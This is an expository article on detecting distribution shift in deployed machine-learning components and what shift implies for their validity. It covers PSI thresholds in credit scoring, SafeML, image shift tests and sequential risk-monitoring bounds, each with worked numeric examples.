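# Distribution shift as evidence that a machine-learning component is no longer valid

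## What validity and distribution shift mean

Distribution shift is any difference between the process that produced a machine-learning model's reference data, usually the data developers used to train or check it, and the process that produces the data it receives in use. The model is typically one component of a larger system, such as a classifier that flags abnormal X-rays for a radiologist, a forecaster behind a shop's orders, or the camera software that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a runway. Developers test the component before release, but afterwards the correct answers often arrive late or never. Operators therefore watch the inputs instead and treat a marked change as a sign that they can no longer rely on the component. Engineers and statisticians disagree about how reliable that sign is.

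### What a test result covers

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two neural networks on chest X-rays from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both, unchanged, on images from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. They mainly measured AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random image with a given finding above a random image without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For one of the networks, average AUROC fell from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford over the eight findings labelled at both places. Over the ten findings they could check in Hanoi, it rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893. Chapagai and colleagues think cleaner labels may explain the rise, since five radiologists agreed on the Hanoi labels, while software extracted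 the NIH labels from written reports.

A hospital needs a network that ranks images well, but someone also has to set the score above which the network flags an image. With thresholds tuned at NIH, the same network's sensitivity for edema (the share of true cases it flags) fell from 0.424 to 0.008 at Stanford, or about one case in 121, even though it still ranked edema images well. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a similar pattern across several datasets, with much sharper falls in F1, which depends on the threshold, than in AUROC.

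So the 0.857 remains true for NIH patients, machines and labels. The figure applies to Stanford or Hanoi only if there is reason to think the hospitals are alike in the respects that matter.

In symbols, let X be an input and Y its correct answer. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of every pairing of input and answer. For a component f and a loss ℓ that scores each mistake, the risk is the expected loss:

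R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X,Y) drawn from P.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, risk is simply the error rate. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) separates risk from empirical risk, the average loss on a finite sample, and notes that the gap between a test-set average and the true error of a fixed model shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the test set grows. The subscript matters more than the sample size, though. Once the component works on data from another distribution Q, its risk is R_Q(f), and a million more test images from P only sharpen the estimate of R_P(f). (AUROC compares pairs of images, so it is not an average loss of this form, but it depends on P in the same way.)

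### Two senses of "valid"

A component may be called valid because it meets its requirement, such as an error rate under 5%, in its current operating context, meaning the conditions, population and equipment around it. It may also be called valid because the tests that showed it meeting the requirement still apply. If a Hanoi hospital had installed the NIH network, no existing test would have applied there, even though the network would have scored higher on ranking than it did at the NIH.

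The component and its loss function are fixed, so its risk can change only if the distribution changes. A loss of performance therefore implies a loss of evidence, unless the original test result was misleading by chance. The reverse does not hold, because the distribution can change without raising the risk. This makes lapsed evidence easier to establish than lost performance, but also a weaker finding.

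Safety engineers mostly use "validity" in the evidence sense. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) describe the safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. A component's test results serve as evidence in that argument. The argument holds for a specified environment, the operational design domain, and engineers cannot assume its guarantees hold outside that domain, even though the system could still work perfectly well there.

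Much of the disagreement about shift alarms comes from mixing the two senses. Suppose a monitor fires, and an engineer labels a few hundred recent inputs and finds that accuracy has not dropped. She will probably log a false alarm. A safety assessor who accepts all the same facts could call the alarm correct, because nobody had grounds for trusting the component on the new data until the engineer labelled those inputs.

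In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers monitoring X-ray classifiers should report separately whether a shift is statistically detectable, whether it alters information the classifier uses, and whether it worsens a particular measure of performance. A shift is harmful if it raises risk above a stated tolerance and benign otherwise, so the move to Stanford could be benign under a requirement on AUROC but harmful under one on edema sensitivity.

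### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution of X and Y factors in two ways, P(X,Y) = P(X)·P(Y|X) and P(X,Y) = P(Y)·P(X|Y). Researchers usually name a shift according to which factor has changed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes, while the relation P(Y|X) between input and correct answer stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a program trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the training data contained no cartoons.

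Under label shift, the frequency of the answers, P(Y), changes, while the distribution of inputs for each answer, P(X|Y), stays the same. This happens in flu season, for example. Suppose 80% of people with flu cough and 20% of people without it do. When 10% of a clinic's patients have flu, 26% of them cough, and a coughing patient has flu with probability 0.31. When half the patients have flu, 50% cough and that probability is 0.80. The best guess for a coughing patient changes from no flu to flu, even though flu causes the same symptoms as before.

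Under concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. The textbook's example is the name for a soft drink, which varies across the United States, so a label that is correct in one state can be wrong in another. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness also change over time.

Authors disagree about what counts as concept shift. Hodge and colleagues use the term only when P(X) stays the same. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) describes a popular taxonomy in which concept shift also includes a change in P(X|Y) with constant answer frequencies, and all remaining shifts form a separate class. In *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) use "concept drift" for any change in the distribution and "real drift" for a change in P(Y|X). For monitoring, the most useful convention is to count every change in P(Y|X) as concept shift, whether or not the inputs move,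 because such a change can make previously correct answers wrong. Under this convention, concept shift overlaps with label shift, which usually changes P(Y|X) too, as the flu figures show and as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) indicates in its table of shift types. Calling a change label shift then also means that the new answer frequencies explain all of it.

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that concept shift is ill-defined where old and new inputs do not overlap. If the old data contained no cartoons, there is no old P(Y|X) for a cartoon to compare with the new one.

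Real shifts rarely involve only one kind of change. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and tested them on X-rays from elsewhere, including the NIH. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, a difference in P(Y). P(X) also differed, because Mount Sinai's patients were on average 16 years older and most of its images came from portable machines on inpatient wards. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai reports used a looser rule than the one behind the NIH labels, counting an image as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The same image could therefore have a different "correct" label in each dataset.

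The right fix depends on the kind of shift. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) consider an aircraft that taxis using a camera and software that estimates its distance and angle from the centreline. If the camera degrades, the images become grainier but the true deviations don't change, and the remedy is a new camera. A new airport changes the images and also the deviations, because its runway has a different width, so the remedy is to collect more data and retrain.

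### Measuring a change without the answers

How soon an operator can check a component's predictions depends on the task. A forecast of tomorrow's share price can be checked by tomorrow evening. A lender learns of a default months or years after the decision, and never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Checking an X-ray classifier takes a radiologist's time, which the classifier was meant to save. Zech and colleagues labelled 405 Mount Sinai reports by hand, then trained text software to label the rest of a 42,396-image collection. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that operators do not see labels for live data unless they invest in a complex annotation pipeline.

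Operators have two sets of unlabelled inputs, the reference data and the recent data. A distributional distance measures the difference between them as a single number. For example, a component might receive two types of input, A and B, such as X-rays from a fixed machine and from a portable one. The reference data contain equal shares of each, while the recent data are 90% A and 10% B.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in share: ½(|0.9 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.5|) = 0.4. It is also the largest gap between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. The population stability index (PSI), a favourite in credit scoring, multiplies each change in share by the logarithm of the ratio of new share to old:

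PSI = (0.9 − 0.5)·ln(0.9/0.5) + (0.1 − 0.5)·ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.235 + 0.644 ≈ 0.88.

Nearly three quarters of that total comes from the type that became rare. Total variation is at most 1, but PSI has no upper limit and becomes infinite if a type disappears, so analysts choose their bins carefully.

The table adds the other common measures for the same case. Where a measure needs numbers, A counts as 1 and B as 0.

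| Measure | Computation | 50/50 to 90/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Half the sum of absolute changes in share | 0.40 |
| PSI | Sum of (new − old share) × ln(new ÷ old share) | 0.88 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Largest gap between the cumulative curves of one numerical feature | 0.40 |
| Wasserstein-1 | Least average distance over which probability must travel to turn the old distribution into the new | 0.40 |
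| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | Distance between the average feature vectors of the two samples, under a chosen kernel | 0.57 |
| Fréchet distance (squared) | Squared gap between means plus a term for the gap in spread, after fitting a normal distribution to each sample | 0.20 |
| Old-against-new classifier | Accuracy at telling recent inputs from reference inputs, in equal numbers | 0.70 at best |

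These figures are on different scales. Wasserstein-1 is measured in the units of the feature, so coding the types as 0 and 10 would raise it to 4 but leave Kolmogorov-Smirnov at 0.4. The MMD entry uses the simplest kernel, which gives 1 for two inputs of the same type and 0 otherwise, and its value would change with the kernel. For several features, the squared Fréchet distance is ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½), where μ and Σ are the fitted means and covariances. Researchers mostly apply the Fréchet distance and MMD to images, after a network has converted each image into a list of features. Badea and colleagues reduced a network's 1,024 internal features to 64, passed these through 256 random nonlinear functions, and approximated squared MMD by the squared distance between the two average results. None of the figures in the table depends on how often the component errs on A or B.

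Even two samples from the same source differ a little, so a distance between samples needs a significance test. Badea and colleagues pooled 200 reference images with 200 current ones, reshuffled the pool into two random halves 999 times, and counted how often a random split produced a gap at least as large as the real one. If random splits almost never do, chance is a poor explanation for the real gap. The test only checks whether a difference exists, so with enough data it will detect even a trivial one.

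The classifier in the last row is both a distance and a test. It is a second model trained to tell recent inputs from reference inputs. If the two sources are identical, no model can be right more than half the time in the long run. In the worked case, the best rule guesses "recent" for every A and "reference" for every B. It is right for 90% of the recent inputs and half of the reference ones, so its accuracy is 0.70. In general, the best accuracy is ½(1 + total variation). *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to check for shift as inputs arrive. It pairs each new input with an old one, and the model guesses which is newer. A score starts at 1; a right guess multiplies it by about 1.46 and a wrong one by about 0.54. With no shift, the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100, so the alarm goes off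 at 100. Thirteen right guesses in a row are enough to trigger it. When Hindy and colleagues added noise to simulated runway images, the alarm took about 15 samples on average. For the milder shift from 50/50 to 90/10, with 70% right guesses, it would take roughly 60.

### A shifted population and an odd input

All of these methods compare collections of inputs. Luo and colleagues state that their alarm does not protect against a sudden rare event, and they doubt that anyone can make a claim about a distribution from one sample. A single upside-down X-ray might be the start of a trend or a technician's mistake. Even without a shift, an input type that makes up one in 10,000 images will appear about five times in 50,000.

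Engineers use an out-of-distribution (OOD) score to measure how unfamiliar a single input is, given the reference data. A high score can be a good reason to send that X-ray to a human, but it does not show that the population has changed. Unremarkable scores likewise do not show that the population has stayed the same. In the move from 50/50 to 90/10, every recent input is of a type that makes up half the reference data, so each could have an unremarkable OOD score even though the mix has shifted substantially.

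### The inference from shift to unreliability

A shift alarm relies on the inference that if the inputs have changed, the component is unreliable. Operators rely at least as often on the converse, that if the component were unreliable, its inputs would have changed. Hardly anyone states this second inference, but operators make it in practice when they see no alarm and conclude that the component is still reliable.

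Statistical evidence that the inputs have changed can be very strong even when evidence that the model has become less reliable is mixed. Zech and colleagues trained a model to identify where an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images, 99.95% of the NIH images and 95.6% of those from a patient-care network in Indiana. Their pneumonia model, trained on Mount Sinai images, scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and clearly worse, 0.717, at NIH. In Indiana it scored 0.756, which they could not distinguish from its Mount Sinai score, but with only 39 pneumonia cases there they could easily have missed a real drop.

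Badea and colleagues deliberately shifted an X-ray network's internal features in a direction that its final layer ignores, so that the shift would not affect the network's outputs. A monitor on those features raised an alarm in all six trials, although the outputs changed by at most about 4 parts in 10¹⁴.

There are four serious positions on what a distribution shift shows about a component's validity. The first is that distance from the reference data is itself a warning, because accuracy can collapse late and suddenly, like the bolt in Luo and colleagues' example that slowly loosens but stays serviceable until it falls out. The second is that only outcomes can show whether performance has dropped, so operators should put their effort into getting correct answers to check the component's outputs against, even if those answers come late or cover only a small sample. Chapagai and colleagues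 are closer to the third, which judges a shift by the model's behaviour, especially its confidence, because a change that never affects the outputs cannot cause errors. The fourth, which comes most naturally to safety engineers, is that an alarm means the evidence for relying on the component has been lost, whether or not its accuracy has changed.

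## The case for treating distance from the reference data as a warning

An ordinary program will often crash or raise an exception when it receives the wrong kind of input, but a classifier returns a label for whatever it receives. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) argues that machine-learning systems therefore tend to fail silently, and that engineers should make them raise a warning when their inputs change.

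Distance can serve as a warning because test results become weaker evidence about a component as its live inputs move away from the test data, even if nobody yet knows how accuracy has changed. A distance is available immediately and, in its simplest form, needs no access to the model, so a bank or hospital can compute one for a component it bought. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) add in *Keep your Distance* that some rival monitors suit only one type of network, and that others need too much computing power to run in real time. They don't expect distance alone to be enough for a safety argument.

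Some people who hold this view claim only that a large distance is a reason to investigate. Others make the much stronger claim that it proves the component is no longer valid. Credit scorers use a rule of thumb that includes both claims.

### Population stability in credit scoring

A scorecard is a model that scores loan applicants and sorts them into risk buckets, often ten of equal size. Du Pisanie and Visagie (2020), in *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards*, explain that scorecards are slow and expensive to build, so lenders like to use them for a long time. To check that a scorecard still fits, a lender compares the current share of applicants in each bucket with the share when the scorecard was new, and summarises the changes as a population stability index (PSI). Under the customary rule, a PSI below 0.1 means the population is stable, a PSI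 between 0.1 and 0.25 means the lender should investigate, and a PSI of 0.25 or more means the scorecard is no longer valid. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, notes that a high PSI can lead to an internal investigation or an audit by the Federal Reserve.

In *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023), Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues call 0.1 and 0.25 the Lewis constants, after E. M. Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring, and consider them arbitrary. The rule has spread beyond banks. Alibaba Cloud's *population stability index* page gives the same two thresholds to users of its machine-learning platform. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* uses 0.1 and 0.2, but advises users to consider changing them based on how well they correspond to the model's performance.

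Neither number was derived from how often chance alone would produce it. Even when nothing has changed, chance keeps PSI slightly above zero. In that case, n × PSI, where n is the sample size, approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are buckets. With ten buckets, it exceeds 16.9 about one time in twenty. For 68 applicants, that corresponds to a PSI of 0.25, so a small lender could regularly reject a good scorecard by chance. For 100,000 applicants, it corresponds to a PSI of 0.00017. Du Pisanie and Visagie simulated a million samples without any shift at each of four sizes, from 1,000 to a million applicants, and none reached a PSI of 0.1.

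A large lender has the opposite problem. Potgieter and colleagues give an example with 2,000 clients in which the share in one bucket rises from 10% to 18.2%. The PSI is 0.083, which the rule treats as stable. (Minitab suggests that larger samples may need larger thresholds because PSI tends to rise with sample size. The chance part of PSI actually shrinks as the sample grows.)

PSI also depends on the choice of buckets. If the shares in ten buckets change from 10% each to alternately 5% and 15%, PSI is 0.275 and the scorecard fails. If the lender merges neighbouring buckets in pairs, each of the five new buckets still holds 20%, and PSI is zero. An empty bucket makes PSI infinite. Haas and Sibbald's *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* offers a related measure that is more numerically stable.

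A threshold based on the chi-square distribution would fix the false alarms in small samples, but it would be useless in large ones. Du Pisanie and Visagie found that with 100,000 clients, such a test almost always rejects stability when the bucket shares move from 10% to alternately 9.9% and 10.1%. Few lenders would rebuild a scorecard over so small a change. They suggest that the lender state the largest relative change it will accept in any bucket, such as 20%, and ignore buckets to which it doesn't lend. Potgieter and colleagues also build in a tolerance, with cut-offs that depend on the sample size and the number of buckets. Both proposals clearly improve on the old rule, but the lender still has to choose a tolerance that suits its own business, because comparing populations gives no information about losses.

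An economic downturn can make the same kinds of applicant, with the same scores, default more often. This is a concept shift in which the inputs don't move, so PSI stays near zero and no choice of threshold helps. Du Pisanie and Visagie list it among the ways a scorecard becomes unusable, and say that lenders need other measures to detect it.

### SafeML

Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020), in *SafeML*, proposed a similar check for classifiers in safety-critical systems such as cars. It has four steps:

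1. After training, engineers store the distribution of each input feature, separately for each class, as a cumulative curve.
2. In use, the monitor collects live inputs in a buffer. Their true classes are unknown, so it sorts them by the classifier's own predictions.
3. It computes the distance between the stored and live curves, using Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Wasserstein or a similar measure. A later version also resamples the data to check whether chance could explain the distance.
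4. If the distance is small, the system trusts the classifier. If it is slightly over the threshold, the system collects more data. If it is far over, the system hands control to a person or a fallback, for example by asking the driver to take the wheel.

Sorting inputs by predicted class gives SafeML one plausible way to detect errors. If the classifier labels some cats as dogs, the live "dogs" may look less like the stored ones. But the misclassified cats are probably the ones that look most like dogs.

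Aslansefat and colleagues justify the link between distance and accuracy with a result about overlapping classes. Suppose a classifier separates two equally common classes by a threshold on one measurement. Even the best threshold makes more errors when the classes overlap more, so error falls as the gap between the classes' cumulative curves grows. The paper then applies this reasoning to the curves for the training data and the live data, and assumes that error rises with the gap. This doesn't follow from the first result. The gap between old and new data determines how well a model could tell old inputs from new ones. That is a separate matter from how well the deployed classifier distinguishes its classes, and theorems that connect the two need further assumptions.

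In their own experiments, they tried to estimate accuracy from distance on an artificial dataset called XOR, in which no straight line separates the two classes. For four classifiers that could handle this, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance gave an estimated accuracy of about 0.93, a little below the true worst-case figures of 0.975 to 0.996. For a classifier that can only draw a straight line, true accuracy averaged 0.59, but the estimates from five distances ranged from 0.76 to 0.99. The validation data came from the same source as the training data, so the distances were small however bad the classifier was. At best, a distance can suggest that accuracy has changed from a level somebody has already measured.

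Aslansefat and colleagues called their findings preliminary. They accepted that some models withstand a shift, and suggested that in those cases the distances could help document the model's robustness.

### Setting the sample size and the threshold

The 2020 method left users to decide how many inputs to buffer and how much distance to tolerate. Farhad and colleagues chose the buffer size by power analysis. A test's power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size, which rises with the number of samples. They expressed the difference between training and test data as Cohen's d, the gap between two means in units of standard deviation, and calculated how many samples the test would need to detect it reliably. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, the driving styles needed at most 91 samples. They multiplied this by 1.3 as a safety margin and rounded up to 120, which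 is four seconds of driving at 30 frames a second.

To set the threshold, they ran the trained model on held-out data and measured how far the misclassified inputs, as a group, were from a sample of the training data. They used this distance as the starting threshold, then raised it in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation to see how many false alarms they could remove without losing true ones.

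The simulated drivers ranged from a safe one, who stayed 30% under the speed limit and obeyed every sign, to a dangerous one, who drove 30% over the limit and ignored every sign. Farhad and colleagues trained three types of classifier on the driving data. For all three, misclassified inputs were three to four times as far from the training data as correctly classified ones on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov measure. For the nearest-neighbour classifier, the average distance was 0.083 for misclassified inputs and 0.019 for correctly classified ones. Small groups look more distant by chance, and there were fewer misclassified inputs, but these were still further away when the researchers drew equal numbers from both groups.

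They then tested the alarm on batches of 120 inputs. For a moderate driver, they found a suitable threshold for every measure except Kolmogorov-Smirnov, which the 2020 paper had rated the most effective overall. For the dangerous driver, the trade-off between true and false alarms was far worse. The test was also easy, because the classifier got everything wrong in the batches that should have triggered the alarm and 80% right in the batches that should not. An operator is more likely to need to tell 80% accuracy from 70%, and this experiment doesn't show whether SafeML could do that.

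The second test used a German collection of traffic-sign photographs. The network classified 99.73% of them correctly, which left too few errors to study, so the researchers excluded one class of sign and treated it as out of scope. Accuracy fell to 97.5%. Judging by those two figures, about nine in ten of the errors were photographs of the excluded sign. With a suitable threshold, distance completely separated correct from incorrect classifications.

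This is good evidence that distance can reveal a kind of input the network has never learned. It is also the most favourable case for the method, because a network can't correctly name a sign that isn't among its possible answers. The result is much weaker evidence about familiar signs in fog or at dusk. This version measures distance using features from the network's last layer instead of raw pixels, so it needs access to the model.

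### From distant errors to error rates

The threshold method starts with known errors and shows that they lie far from the training data. An operator has to infer a batch's error rate from its distance to the training data, and the method's result doesn't justify that inference.

Suppose inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct answer is "low" below 0.45 and "high" above 0.55, and in between it is a coin toss. A classifier that switches at 0.5 is wrong 5% of the time, and all its errors lie between 0.45 and 0.55. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between those errors and the reference data is 0.45, against about 0.02 for the correctly classified inputs. An engineer might reasonably set the threshold at 0.45. Now a new population arrives, with every input between 0 and 0.04. Its distance is 0.96, more than twice the threshold, and the classifier makes no errors at all. (Comparing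 the data separately for each predicted class doesn't help: the distances are 0.90 for the errors and 0.92 for the new population.)

The errors in this example are distant as a group because they fall in one narrow band, although each is an ordinary input. Any group of inputs selected for a reason tends to differ from the whole, so the finding of Farhad and colleagues meets only a minimum requirement. If errors had been no more distant than correct answers, the threshold could not have separated them. But to show that distance predicts error rates, researchers would need to collect many new populations, measure the distance and accuracy of each, and check whether accuracy falls as distance rises.

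Farhad and colleagues rely on the 2020 paper for a negative correlation between distance and accuracy. In that paper, Aslansefat and colleagues correlated distance with the type of network traffic, such as normal use or a particular attack, not with accuracy. They also plotted distance against accuracy, but they used 100 random splits of a single day's traffic, so none of the splits contained a new population.

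### SafeML in 2025

Two of SafeML's original developers have since moved away from relying on a threshold alone. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025), which they co-wrote, describes a simulated platoon of automated vehicles that follows a human-driven one and uses a neural network to read speed-limit signs. SafeML's assessment of each sign feeds into a Bayesian network, a model that combines uncertain evidence through conditional probabilities, along with the vehicle's speed, spacing and sensor quality.

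The Bayesian network gave a 42% probability to "fully safe" and 4% to a critical failure of the sign reader when speed and spacing were in order and there was no alarm. An alarm changed these probabilities to 2% and 54%, and the vehicle switched to a fallback mode. The alarm could therefore outweigh all the other evidence, even though it was formally just one piece of it.

These figures describe how the vehicle responds to an alarm, but there is less evidence on how often the alarm is right. Arshadizadeh and colleagues concentrated on signs that the network had misread, and gave no overall detection rate. Two of the eight flagged cases in their results were signs that the network had read correctly. They accept such false alarms because the fallback is safe and, in their view, not disruptive. They also acknowledge that SafeML misses some errors.

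Their monitor compares the colours in one photograph with the colours in all the training photographs of the predicted sign. Used this way, SafeML gives an out-of-distribution score for a single input instead of testing for a change in the population. One photograph is usually less varied than a whole collection, so even a correctly read sign could look unusual. The most useful missing figure is therefore the share of correctly read signs that set off the alarm.

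SafeML has some official recognition: it is cited in DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning. *Q-SafeML* (2025), which extends the method to quantum machine learning, still describes threshold tuning as a challenge, three years after Farhad and colleagues proposed their solution. It also mentions work that measures distances inside a network's layers.

### Testing images for shift

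Common tests for a difference between two samples lose power as the number of features grows, and even a small photograph contains thousands of numbers. Rabanser and colleagues compared ways around this problem. Their procedure reduces each image to a short list of numbers and then tests whether the lists from old and new images differ. If it tests each number separately, it must correct for the number of tests, because ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with ten tests, at least one must be significant at the 0.5% level to signal a shift.

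The experiments used handwritten digits and small colour photographs, with ten kinds of shift that included adding noise, rotating images, making deliberately misleading alterations, and removing examples of one class. They varied the share of images affected and the number of new images, and repeated each test on five random splits. The table gives the share of shifts each method detected. The last three rows break down the best method's results by the size of the shift.

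| Method or shift | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, tested separately | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Old-against-new classifier | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Deployed classifier's output probabilities, tested separately | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Same method, small shifts | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Same method, medium shifts | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Same method, large shifts | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

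The best method overall compared the probabilities that the deployed classifier assigned to each class on the reference data and on new data. It was designed for label shift but also worked well for other kinds. Rabanser and colleagues present this as good news for practitioners, who can use an existing classifier to detect shift. The result is awkward for anyone who values distance because it can be measured without the model, since the most sensitive detector in the comparison used the model's output.

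Several of the detected shifts were harmless. In one dataset, the old images showed objects from one half of a full turn and the new images showed them from the other half. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new images. The standard split of the handwritten digits into training and test sets, which researchers usually treat as random, also contained a harmless shift. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰).

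Rabanser and colleagues propose a way to judge whether a shift is harmful. They train a classifier to tell old images from new ones, get correct labels for the new images it most confidently calls new, and test the deployed model on them. If the model does badly, they call the shift harmful. They report that this separated harmful from harmless shifts using one label for every hundred to thousand images, but they acknowledge that access to correct labels is a strong assumption. The chosen images are also the least typical of the new data, so if only a tenth of the images have changed, the check could show a severe failure while overall accuracy has barely fallen.

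They left open how to test inputs that arrive in a stream, which Luo and colleagues addressed in 2022 with their recency monitor. The question of harm has stayed open longer, and Badea and colleagues were still studying it in 2026. An operator who can get even a few hundred labels can estimate the current error rate directly by labelling randomly drawn inputs, which is simpler than labelling the strangest ones.

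## The case for measuring outcomes instead

The number of labels an operator needs depends on the precision wanted, not on how many inputs the component handles. If about 10% of answers are wrong, checking 140 randomly chosen inputs will give an estimate within five percentage points of the true error rate about 19 times in 20, whether a hospital takes ten thousand X-rays a year or ten million. The operator can also use labels to detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, which an input monitor will miss.

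On this view, a shift matters only if it raises risk, so the operator should measure risk. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) propose a way to do this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They argue that benign shifts must not trigger a warning, and that operators must be able to check for warnings as often as they like without increasing the chance of a false alarm.

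### A bound that survives repeated checking

Ordinary statistical tests assume a single check, on a sample whose size the analyst fixed in advance. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that someone who runs such a test every day at the 5% level will almost certainly see a false alarm within a year, even if the model never changes. Splitting the 5% among all future checks restores control, but Podkopaev and Ramdas found in simulations that this makes the test much less sensitive. Their own method has four steps:

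1. Before release, use labelled reference data to compute an upper confidence bound, U, on the original risk.
2. Choose a tolerance, ε, and draw the alarm line at U + ε.
3. As labels arrive, keep updating a lower confidence bound, L_t, on the current risk after t labels.
4. Raise the alarm as soon as L_t > U + ε.

If the current risk is within the tolerance, an alarm can occur only if U was too low or some L_t was too high. The operator chooses U so that the probability of it being too low is at most δ_S. The lower bounds come from a *confidence sequence*, so the probability that any of them is ever too high is at most δ_T, however long monitoring continues. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most δ_S + δ_T.

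This argument requires a loss with a known maximum, but no assumptions about the inputs. If a hospital replaced all its X-ray machines and the error rate stayed within the tolerance, the chance of an alarm would be no higher than before.

### A worked example

Suppose a component made 100 errors on 2,000 labelled reference cases, or 5%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, adds a margin of √(ln(1/0.025) / (2 × 2,000)) ≈ 0.03. The operator can then be 97.5% confident that the original risk was at most 8%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the alarm line is 13%.

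One way to get the lower bound is to keep a running score, as in Luo and colleagues' recency monitor, and bet against the claim that the error rate is 13% or less. The score again starts at 1, and each error multiplies it by 1.87 and each correct answer by 0.87. At an error rate of exactly 13%, the average multiplier is 0.13 × 1.87 + 0.87 × 0.87 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. At that error rate, the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. When the score reaches 40, the lower bound on the error rate passes 13% and the alarm goes off.

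Suppose the hospital now switches to portable machines. The images look quite different, and the error rate rises to 8%. The average multiplier is 0.95. After 100 labelled cases with eight errors, the score is about 0.0004 and an alarm is very unlikely. If the error rate had risen to 25% instead, the score would have reached 42 after 72 cases with 18 errors.

Because the method is cautious, it will probably never detect an error rate of 12%, which exceeds the original 5% by more than the tolerance but lies below the alarm line. More reference data or a better bound would narrow the gap between the highest tolerated error rate and the alarm line. With bounds that adapt to how much the losses vary, Podkopaev and Ramdas needed only 1,000 reference cases for a margin of about 2.5 points.

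They also tested the method on images. They trained a small network on clean handwritten digits, then altered the digits by blurring them, drawing zigzags over them, or slightly moving and distorting them. The last change looks the mildest to a person, but it was the only one that consistently raised the error rate beyond the tolerance of ten points, and this held for all five networks they trained. In a second experiment they added fog to small colour photographs, and only the densest of three levels consistently triggered an alarm.

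### A change that comes late

When the distribution keeps changing, the guarantee applies to the *running risk*, the average over the whole period since monitoring began. A long record of good performance can therefore hide a recent failure. If a component's error rate is 5% for 1,000 labelled cases and then rises to 25%, its running average passes 13% only after 667 cases at the higher rate.

As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test with every case and raising the alarm when any test does. This weakens the guarantee, because the operator now knows only that the average wait before a false alarm is at least 1/δ cases. At δ = 0.05 that average could be as low as 20 cases, so an operator who wants at least 10,000 must set δ at 0.0001. In the worked example, the score would then have to reach 10,000 instead of 40, which takes about 180 cases after a jump to 25%. That is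 still much quicker than waiting for the running average. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) propose another sequential method in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* and show that its expected delay shrinks as the rise in risk grows.

### Stretching a few true labels

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses labels made by a second model to estimate a component's error rate, then corrects the estimate with a few true labels. Suppose the second model labels 1,500 recent inputs, and the component's answers differ from 12% of those labels. A person labels another 100 inputs. On these, the component disagrees with the second model 14% of the time but is wrong 20% of the time. The model-made labels therefore understate the error rate by six percentage points, so the corrected estimate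 is 12% + 6% = 18%.

The general formula is

estimated risk = η·A + (B − η·C),

where A is the average loss against model-made labels on the inputs without true labels, B is the average loss against true labels on the others, and C is the average loss against model-made labels on those same others. The number η sets how far to rely on the second model, and Zhang and colleagues tune it using earlier data only. If both groups of inputs come from the same distribution, A and C are equal on average and cancel out, however bad the second model is. The false-alarm guarantee therefore needs no assumption about the quality of the model-made labels, unlike methods that estimate accuracy with no true labels at all.

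A bad second model can still delay the alarm. Even a good one widens the possible range of a single estimate from between 0 and 1 to between −η and 1 + η, which loosens the confidence bound. The method is faster only if the extra labels reduce random variation enough to compensate.

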